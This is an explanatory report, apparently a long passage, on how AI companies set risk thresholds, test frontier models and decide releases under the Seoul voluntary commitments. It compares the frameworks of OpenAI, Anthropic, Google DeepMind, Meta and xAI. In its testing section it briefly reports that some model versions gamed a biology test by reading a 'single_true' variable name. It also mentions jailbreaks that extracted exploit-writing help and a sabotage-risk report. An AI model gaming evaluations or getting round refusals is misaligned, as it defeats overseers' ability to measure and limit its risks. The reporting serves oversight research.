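# How frontier AI developers certify their own models under international voluntary commitments

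## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI companies. Each company promises to set limits on severe risk from its models, test its most advanced models against those limits, and hold back any model that exceeds them. The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. The UK had hosted the first such summit at Bletchley Park six months earlier.

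Sixteen companies agreed at the start. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two were South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two were from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other three were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the two governments had "secured" these promises. They brought the companies together and announced the result, but they are not parties to the pledge and took on no duties under it.

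The UK government's web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the signatories. The government last updated the page on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, four companies joined the list that day: the chip designer Nvidia; Magic AI, a Californian firm that works on automating research and code; and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. They brought the total to twenty. The Chinese company DeepSeek is not on the list.

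The Seoul commitments are separate from the Seoul AI Business Pledge, in which fourteen companies promised on the summit's final day to "minimise risks" and help socially vulnerable people, as TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development* reported. Several companies, including Google and Samsung, signed both.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces the idea behind the Seoul commitments to policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written for themselves. In effect, the other signatories promised to do what these three companies were already doing.

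### The eight paragraphs

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) consists of a preamble, three outcomes the companies are to reach, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text.

In the preamble, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier AI responsibly, and to show how by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. The companies also affirm a list of current best practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and protecting unreleased model weights,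 the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy and run.

The pledge defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A model at the frontier in May 2024 is far behind it now. The pledge does not name anyone to decide whether a given model still counts, so each company decides for its own products.

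Five of the eight paragraphs deal with the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks over its whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting who gets access, or protecting its files. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Companies should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by outsiders, such as independent evaluators, the company's home government (that of the country where it has its headquarters) or other bodies which that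 government thinks suitable.

Paragraph II is the most important. In it, each company promises to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk, without adequate safeguards, "would be deemed intolerable". The phrase doesn't specify who decides this, but under the rest of the paragraph the company itself sets the thresholds, assesses whether a model has breached them, and monitors how close the model has come to doing so.

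A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company says it must add safeguards or stop. It ought to be based on a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company will accept, ideally stated as a severity of harm and a probability. An example would be "no more than one chance in ten thousand per year of an accident that kills a thousand people". The signatories did not promise any such number. They may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. They should explain how they arrived at the thresholds and give examples of situations they would find intolerable.

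Paragraph II does give outsiders a role in setting thresholds. Companies should define them with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and the thresholds should fit relevant international agreements those governments have joined. Those agreements differ by country. China, for example, did not sign the Seoul Declaration, the governments' own statement at the same summit, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes, though a Chinese company had signed the Seoul commitments.

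Under paragraph III, companies describe how they will choose and implement safeguards to keep risks within their thresholds. Under paragraph IV, they set out what they will do when a model reaches or passes a threshold. Companies may continue developing and deploying the model "only if they assess" that the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, would stay below the threshold. The other commitments depend on this decision, and the company that wants to release the product makes it. Paragraph IV also contains the pledge's strictest promise, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold. In paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this and to take account of emerging standards and science.

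The second outcome is accountability. Its only paragraph, number VI, covers internal arrangements. The companies promise to develop and review their own governance, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide enough resources. They do not name anyone to whom they will be accountable.

Under the third outcome, transparency, paragraph VII commits companies to tell the public how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share fuller information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework and their adherence to it. A company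 that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

### One model, from test to release

In a hypothetical case, a company states in its safety framework that, without strong safeguards, it will treat as intolerable any model that gives someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. As the company finishes training a new model, its staff test it with written questions about laboratory problems, then with longer tasks in which experts watch whether the model gets people past the steps where they usually fail. The model does well enough that the staff cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold.

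So the company adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse such requests, installs a filter to detect them, and tightens security around the weights. Red-teamers spend some weeks trying to get round the filter. Staff then write an analysis of the residual risk, and senior managers read it and conclude that the risk is now below the threshold. The company releases the model with a system card, a report that gives the model's test results and the developer's reasons for releasing it.

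This sequence is common in the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safety frameworks as built around "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a certain capability, the company takes certain steps. The frameworks commonly require companies to evaluate capabilities before safeguards are applied, and afterwards to analyze residual risk or make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Real developers have also had the invented company's trouble with ruling things out. In 2025, several announced either that a new model had set off an early-warning alert or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

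No one outside the company in the story had to approve anything. The managers might have asked a government institute to repeat the tests, as some companies do. The Seoul commitments would have allowed them to release the model without asking, or to ask and then disagree with the institute's findings.

### The four roles

Checking a product against a standard involves four jobs: writing the standard, testing the product, judging whether the results are good enough, and reporting whether the producer has complied. The Seoul text assigns these jobs as follows.

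| Role | What the company does | What outsiders may do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Sets the thresholds and describes the safeguards (II, III) | Give input, as appropriate |
| Testing | Assesses risks before deployment and, as appropriate, earlier (I) | Supply results for the company to consider, as appropriate |
| Judging the result | Decides whether a model has breached a threshold and whether residual risk is low enough (II, IV) | Take part if the company invites them (VIII) |
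| Reporting compliance | Publishes how it has carried out the pledge and decides what to withhold (VII) | Receive fuller information, as appropriate |

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. Three of those uses concern the role of governments or other outsiders, and the fourth leaves open how much assessment a company does before and during training. The commitments don't provide for anyone but the company to decide what is appropriate. They use "will" for assessing risks, setting thresholds and publishing, but "should" for considering outside results, seeking input and sharing details with governments. Paragraph I contains one small exception to the company's discretion, since the home government's opinion determines which additional bodies' results the company should look at, though the company only has to consider them.

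A company could give a role to an outsider and still comply fully. It could, for example, adopt a threshold written by its home government or bind itself to an outside evaluator's verdict. One far-reaching form of outside involvement is the embedded evaluator, an assessor from another organisation with lasting, employee-like access inside the developer. The Seoul text doesn't mention embedded evaluators, but paragraph VIII would require the company to explain the arrangement. The pledge sets a minimum, which a company can meet by filling all four roles itself.

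### Declaration and certification

"Self-certification" here means a developer's own statement that its model meets a standard, usually one the developer wrote. The word does not appear in the Seoul commitments, and nobody issues a certificate under them.

People who check products for a living would object to the term "certify". *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, distinguishes statements of conformity by who makes them. The first party is the person or organisation that provides the product or is itself under assessment. A second party has an interest as a user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A first party's statement that its product meets the requirements is called a declaration, whereas certification is written assurance from a third party.

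ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the companion standard on suppliers' declarations, states that the term "self-certification" is "deprecated and should not be used" because people may confuse a supplier's statement with a certification body's.

The ISO/IEC standard classes an outside body's assessment as first-party if that body acts on the company's behalf and under its control. A third-party assessment is done by a body that neither built the model nor buys it, and that the builder does not control. Governments are harder to classify. The standard includes regulators who protect consumers among its examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests. A home government that tested a model for its citizens' sake might therefore not be a third party, especially if its own ministries bought the model.

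A declaration can be a serious document. Under the 2004 ISO/IEC standard, it must identify the product, for instance by model number, list all the standards the product meets, state any limits on the declaration's validity, and carry the name and signature of a responsible person. The issuer must have procedures for reviewing the declaration when the design or the standards change. The declaration may cite tests by outsiders, but the issuer remains fully responsible for it. The standard also recommends that someone other than the signer review the test results.

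The companies promised less in Seoul than a manufacturer does in a declaration of conformity. They agreed to publish a framework and to be open about how they carry it out. They did not agree to sign a statement that each model meets the framework, or to separate the people who review the tests from those who approve the release. A system card comes closest to a declaration, and a careful one may contain more technical evidence than any supplier's form, but the developer chooses what goes into it. The larger difference is that a manufacturer typically declares conformity to a regulation or standard that others helped write, while an AI company under the Seoul commitments uses its own framework. Readers therefore have to assess the framework as well as the model to judge what the company's statement is worth.

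### What the pledge lacks

No one enforces the Seoul commitments, and no office in London or Seoul is responsible for checking whether signatories keep them. AGORA lists the text as a private-sector proposal that no authority has enacted. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly reports that it asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The magazine had reason to ask, since four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, and three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report it cites.

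The text also sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, neither a fine nor a procedure for removing it from the list of signatories. In the United States, however, a public promise can have legal effects that its text doesn't mention. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, on a later pledge between the White House and leading AI companies, reports an argument that publishing such commitments could allow the Federal Trade Commission to punish firms that fail to live up to them. The same reasoning might extend to the Seoul commitments, but it is untested there and would help little against a signatory outside American jurisdiction. It would also be hard to apply to promises this loosely worded, since a regulator would have to show that a company broke a rule that the company itself wrote and interprets.

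Some who welcomed the pledge expected public scrutiny or regulation to supplement it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the UK government press release that it would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, thought it would "obviously" need regulatory measures alongside it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for domestic regulation. On that view, the pledge was a first step, and gaps were to be expected in a document that sixteen companies from several continents could sign on the same day.

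The signatories also share no common threshold. Each agreed to set limits but decides for itself where they lie, so one company may hold back a model while a competitor releases an equally dangerous one, and both will have kept the pledge. Ministers from 27 nations promised at the end of the summit to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Some twenty months later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that there was still no single authoritative and universally accepted set. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the thresholds companies had produced in the meantime as ad hoc, fragmented and backed by limited justification. It adds that one company's precautions protect the public less when its competitors do not take comparable ones.

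Finally, the Seoul commitments provide no body to settle disputes. A researcher who reads a system card might conclude that the developer misread its own test, or that a revised threshold is the old one with the difficult part removed. She can publish her objection, but the company doesn't have to answer it, and any answer would come from the same company that wrote the threshold, ran the test and approved the release.

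## How companies set their own risk thresholds

Under paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds. By December 2025, nine of the twelve companies with a published safety framework had described capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards, according to METR. The other three, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, had not.

Companies usually set a threshold in five steps. The company picks a harm it wants to prevent, then works out how someone could cause that harm with a model's help, or how a model could cause it unaided. It identifies the abilities a model would need for this and chooses a test result that would show a model has them. Finally, it names the safeguards it will require once a model gets that result.

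### From a harm to a test score

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes all five steps for cyberattacks. The harm is an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. One path to that harm is an attacker using a model to break into a network with ordinary defences, for far less money or time than it would take without frontier AI. To make this possible, a model would need abilities such as planning and carrying out an intrusion from start to finish without setting off alarms.

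Meta tests a model's hacking ability in two stages. The model first tries simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. It gets ten attempts at each challenge and needs to succeed only once. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high", holds back deployment and sets harder tasks. Meta would confirm the rating if, for example, the model broke through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering an alert. It would then deploy the model only if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

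Because a model gets ten attempts at each challenge, the first stage is stricter than its 75% threshold suggests. If the attempts are independent, a model with probability p of solving a challenge on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^10 of solving it at least once. This probability reaches 75% when p is about 13%, so a model that fails about 87% of its attempts still goes on to the harder tasks.

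The last two steps are linked, because a model that shows a certain level of danger must also have safeguards that work to a certain level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI that scored twelve companies' frameworks, calls the measurable sign of danger a "key risk indicator" and the measurable sign that safeguards work a "key control indicator". In Meta's example of a control indicator for biology, the model is given a set of questions whose answers could help someone make a biological weapon. It should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the questioner uses typical tricks for getting round safeguards.

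By that measure, a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to three in five of the trick questions. Meta presents the figures as an illustration and asks for other evidence too. Whether 40% is enough depends on how many people would seek unsafe answers, how much those answers would help them, and how much harm they could then do. Stelling and colleagues want companies to use risk modelling to assess these factors and show why meeting the control indicator keeps the remaining risk within the company's tolerance.

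Companies rule out some harms before setting any thresholds. Meta includes a harm only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI similarly requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These criteria keep the list short enough to test, but they exclude slow harms and harms that nobody yet knows how to measure. Meta addresses some of these excluded harms under other policies. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified.

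The companies' lists of risks also differ. Google DeepMind and xAI cover harmful manipulation, for example, while OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Five companies' wording

The wording of these frameworks is hard to compare because it keeps changing, and four of the five companies below revised theirs in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Meta announced its current framework in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI (2026) put its latest version into effect on 30 June, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest, though OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May.

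Chemical and biological weapons allow the closest comparison because all five companies cover them. Google DeepMind's entry in the table uses the wording of version 3.0 (September 2025) as METR reproduces it.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats, with "meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
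| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage; the model must help "significantly" | None given |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
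| Meta, "High" | Small cells with low or moderate skill, in one scenario | Succeed at complex laboratory work; the model must "substantially contribute" | A world without general-purpose AI |
| xAI, no level stated | Malicious actors | Develop, prepare or carry out an attack | None given |

Four of the five describe much the same fear, that a model will let people with little skill or money do what now takes experts. But the decision depends on the words "meaningful", "significantly", "severe" and "substantially", and the companies do not quantify any of them here.

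If a company used the best model already on sale as the baseline for each new one, every release might add only a little to what novices could do, and a long series of models could make them dangerous without any one model crossing the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by fixing its baseline at the tools available in 2021. Anthropic does something similar in a separate threshold for novel weapons, where it suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

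That threshold also defines the people involved and the harm more exactly than Anthropic's entry in the table. It applies when a well-funded team could use a model for work that it would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to do. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

Meta used to set a higher threshold, asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model that made an attack much easier could fall below that threshold if a determined group could have carried out the attack without it. Meta now mainly asks whether the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It still uses "uniquely enable" in part of its "critical" level, for cases where it cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment.

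In its latest framework, xAI promises to compare the remaining risk with "risk tiers" for each category, but does not publish the tiers. Outsiders can learn which dangers the company worries about and which kinds of tests it runs, but not what result would stop a release.

The companies also disagree about how large a harm has to be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says the older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own practice.

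In August 2025, xAI (2025) focused on events causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI (2025) quoted the definition in California law, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. xAI's current version gives no figure. Anthropic also gives no figure and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

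People outside the companies have not agreed on a threshold either. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) defined catastrophe as 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a definition they called "somewhat arbitrary". Their threshold for deaths is 200 times California's.

### Severity without probability

A risk threshold that gives an exact death toll but no probability leaves the acceptable level of risk largely undefined. A hypothetical company might say it will not accept an "unreasonable" risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths per year is the annual probability of the accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If the company considers an annual probability of up to 1 in 100 reasonable, it accepts an expected 10 deaths a year. If it accepts only up to 1 in 1,000,000, the figure is 0.001.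 Both policies fit the company's published limit, though the first allows ten thousand times as much risk.

The risk also adds up across companies. If twelve companies each had an independent 1-in-100 chance of such an accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in a given year would be 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. If each company's chance were 1 in 1,000,000, the combined chance would be about 1 in 83,000.

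None of the five wordings compared above gives a probability, and where the documents mention likelihood, they use adjectives. In August 2025, xAI referred to "foreseeable and non-trivial" risks, and California's definition covers "foreseeable and material" ones. One reader might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hundred deaths trivial, and another might consider it outrageous. The current xAI framework does commit the company to estimating the probability and severity of each risk and to leaving a safety margin, but an estimate can't show whether a risk is acceptable until someone sets the acceptable level.

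Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" comes closest to the right quantity, since expected harm is probability times severity. To apply it, the company has to estimate how often people will attempt an attack. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attack succeeds by ten percentage points, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. With two attempts a year, the model adds 200 expected deaths a year. With one attempt a century, it adds one expected death a year. The model and its test result are the same in both cases, because a model evaluation cannot measure how often people will attempt attacks.

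Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The companies' frameworks often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, either in numbers or in plain description. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, which includes thresholds, was 17%. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would have scored only 39% in this area, the lowest such score among the study's four areas.

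The scores apply to what companies wrote in their 2025 frameworks, so they don't cover Meta's newer test scores or xAI's removal of its figures. They also measure whether a commitment is present, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. But a public threshold is supposed to let others judge the company, which they can't do if its risk tolerance is unwritten. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders will find it hard to examine this tolerance or notice when it weakens.

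### One result under three frameworks

Another hypothetical case shows how much a threshold's wording matters. A company recruits people with science degrees but no laboratory experience and gives them a task required to make a known biological weapon. Of those who use the internet without AI, 10% succeed, compared with 25% of those who also use the new model with its safeguards switched off. The second group's success rate is 15 percentage points higher, or two and a half times as high.

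Under OpenAI's wording, the model probably reaches the "High" level. The volunteers are novices in OpenAI's sense, and the model clearly helped them. The gain over OpenAI's baseline, the tools of 2021, may be larger than 15 points, because the comparison group used today's internet, which is likely to be at least as useful. The classification could be disputed because the model must "enable" novices to create a threat, and three-quarters of the volunteers still failed at a single task. OpenAI's definition does not specify how many must succeed.

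Meta's reviewers could decide either way. A model that more than doubles the success rate seems to contribute substantially. But Meta also says that, where possible, it compares results with the level of performance it thinks would remove a bottleneck, such as expert performance. If experts succeed at this task 60% of the time, novices who succeed 25% of the time are still far behind, and a reviewer could defend a rating of "moderate or lower". The model would have easily passed Meta's old test, because one volunteer in ten succeeded without it, so it did not uniquely enable success at the task.

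The trial isn't enough to show whether the model meets Anthropic's threshold. It covered only one task, and the threshold requires that the model significantly help people both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it. Suppose the whole path has five independent steps, and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If the model raises the chance at every step to 25%, the overall chance becomes 0.25^5, or about 1 in 1,000, a nearly hundredfold increase. If it helps only with the step in the trial, the overall chance rises to 1 in 40,000, two and a half times the original. Anthropic would need to know which of these cases is closer to the truth, and whether the weapon could do catastrophic damage.

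A model with the same test results could therefore need extra safeguards at one company, no extra safeguards at a second and more tests at a third. This could happen even if each company's staff applied their own framework carefully and honestly, and a competitor's staff could read that same framework and reach a different conclusion.

### Why companies might be the right ones to set them

Companies reasonably argue that they should set their own thresholds, and keep them loose, because nobody yet knows enough to do better. Anthropic says it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models a "nascent science" and has no fixed set of tests for every model. Microsoft, as METR quotes it, prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while understanding of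 the risks is still developing. If a legislature had fixed a test score in 2024, it might now be enforcing one that every new model exceeds, or that turned out to have little to do with real attacks.

Stelling and colleagues partly support this. They note that the ceiling for risk analysis may be low because the field has yet to develop some of the practices it needs, whereas companies can borrow good governance from older industries.

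Companies also have much of the relevant knowledge. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research, and a model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Only someone who knows what those employees do could judge that. The threshold is also reached if AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, if a measure combining computing power and algorithmic efficiency usually grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold gain.

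Anthropic has struggled to apply its own thresholds. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so as not to rely on those assessments alone. The need for subjective assessments is good evidence that the science of evaluating models is immature. It also means that when a model is near a threshold, the decision depends on the opinion of people whose employer wants to release it.

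The argument that companies should set thresholds because they know the most is strongest for the technical parts of a threshold. A biologist at an AI company may know better than any official whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, but she has no special knowledge of how many deaths the public should risk, or at what probability, in exchange for a better model. That is a question about values, and most of the people exposed to the risk neither work for the company nor own shares in it. Governments also have better technical information about some dangers. Meta acknowledges that finding the threats for certain catastrophic risks will "necessarily include working with government officials" because of their specific expertise.

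### Thresholds set by others

One compromise is for a public body to decide how much risk is acceptable and for companies to work out which capabilities would exceed it. California has partly done this. Its law specifies a number of casualties and a sum of money, but it gives the probability only as "material" and requires each large developer to describe its own thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but companies define these tiers themselves.

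Anthropic goes further, saying that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Countries would harmonise their standards of evidence. Until such a system exists, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Under this proposal, companies would no longer judge their own safety arguments, and nobody would have to set a numerical risk limit in advance. Anthropic's previous policy promised to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but its current policy does not.

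Alaga and colleagues propose that independent experts grade the companies' frameworks, including the evidence behind the thresholds. One of their methods is the Delphi study, in which experts give grades separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise the grades. They also describe regulation that would require companies to keep risk to an acceptable level without telling them how. The regulator would then have to define "acceptable", and the experts could help with that.

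The main difficulty with an official limit is showing that a model falls below it. If a government set the limit at 1 chance in 100,000 a year of a thousand deaths, the developer would need to turn test scores into a probability, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for an attack that has never happened. The company might produce a reassuring figure. But even a rough estimate would include stated assumptions about the number of attackers, their skill and the strength of the safeguards, which outsiders could challenge much more easily than the word "severe". For now, a public limit on acceptable harm combined with published estimates seems more useful than a precise official test score, which might be outdated within months.

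There is little public evidence that home governments have given the input on thresholds that the Seoul commitments provide for. Meta says that its threat modelling draws on "engagements with governments", but doesn't name the governments or describe any resulting changes. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, and the board can approve them in consultation with a trust that helps oversee the company. The policy doesn't mention a government in that process. xAI's framework mentions government agencies as possible users of restricted features and as recipients of incident reports. Officials may have given advice in private, especially about weapons, where secrecy would be sensible. But the public can't tell whether any government asked for a stricter threshold, or whether a company agreed.

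Legislation has influenced the companies' frameworks more visibly. OpenAI wrote a second framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and xAI, an American company, took the terms for its current risk categories from the European code.

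## How companies test their models and judge the results

A threshold has no effect until someone tests a model and decides whether the model crosses it. OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, cover this process from the choice of tests to the release decision.

### From the first test to the internal report

OpenAI first decides whether its *Preparedness Framework* applies. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent much more capable than earlier ones (even if only employees will use it), and any existing model whose conditions of use change significantly. Unclear cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

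Staff then choose the tests. Many are automated, so the company can run them on each new model. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. OpenAI also carries out slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and red-teaming by experts, partly to check the automated results.

Companies will not have volunteers make a biological weapon to test a model, so they measure something that should accompany the ability to help make one. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. Its four tests for the High level in biology therefore measure whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong. If novices struggle more with something else, such as obtaining materials, the scores will be a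 poor measure of the danger.

The set of tests also changes from model to model. For Astra, OpenAI retired its older hacking tests because recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. It also dropped two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology. In one of these, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model worked out the number from a variable name containing "single_true" in the test's settings. The three replacements use unpublished experimental data, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. OpenAI admits that it is hard to say what score on them would mean danger, and it chose provisional thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts.

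Next, staff try to get the highest score the model can achieve, a process researchers call elicitation. A determined attacker will try many prompts and tools, so a less thorough test would understate the danger. OpenAI says it uses the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. In one test of Astra's hacking ability, the model could search the web and direct up to 64 subagents, while human experts supervised it without giving it any ideas. OpenAI still treats every result as a lower bound, because people may find better techniques after release.

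Whether a model's score reaches the threshold can depend on how the testers count refusals, because a model that declines a question about viruses may still be able to answer it correctly. The table gives Astra's scores on the four High-level biology tests under two ways of counting refusals.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score if refusals count as failures | Score if refusals count as successes |
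|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that comes only from experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The way refusals are counted matters only for the third test. It has 60 questions, so a score of 63.3% means that Astra got 38 right, and the rise to 90% when refusals count as correct implies that it refused another 16. If OpenAI dropped the refused questions, as the outside evaluator SecureBio does in its own tests, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra therefore falls below the threshold if refusals count as wrong, and above it if they count as correct or are dropped.

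OpenAI used the strictest rule, counting refusals as successes, and found Astra above the threshold on three of four tests. It treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. If refusals had counted as failures, Astra would have been above the threshold on only two. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't specify how many tests are enough for a High rating, and leaves that to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how good the tests are.

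When a model has reached a threshold, or seems likely to, staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each with safeguards, and choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works. For Astra, one measure was resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because attackers can keep trying, OpenAI also uses filters to block dangerous answers, and it may restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Its automated red-teaming found new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and the company then took steps against them.

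The results go into two internal documents. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. The Safeguards Report covers how harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and what its authors are unsure about.

### Who makes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities Report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence. After reading the Safeguards Report, it can recommend release, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. At this stage, it also considers how much danger other companies' models already pose.

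The group only advises. Under the framework, OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board is the only body named in the framework that can overrule the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions. Employees can raise concerns and ask for a summary of the test results.

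Other developers have also kept the decision inside the company. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. If they went ahead, they had to share their reasoning with the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release. Both companies have since revised these documents, but developers still do much of the testing in-house, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

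### One model, three measurements

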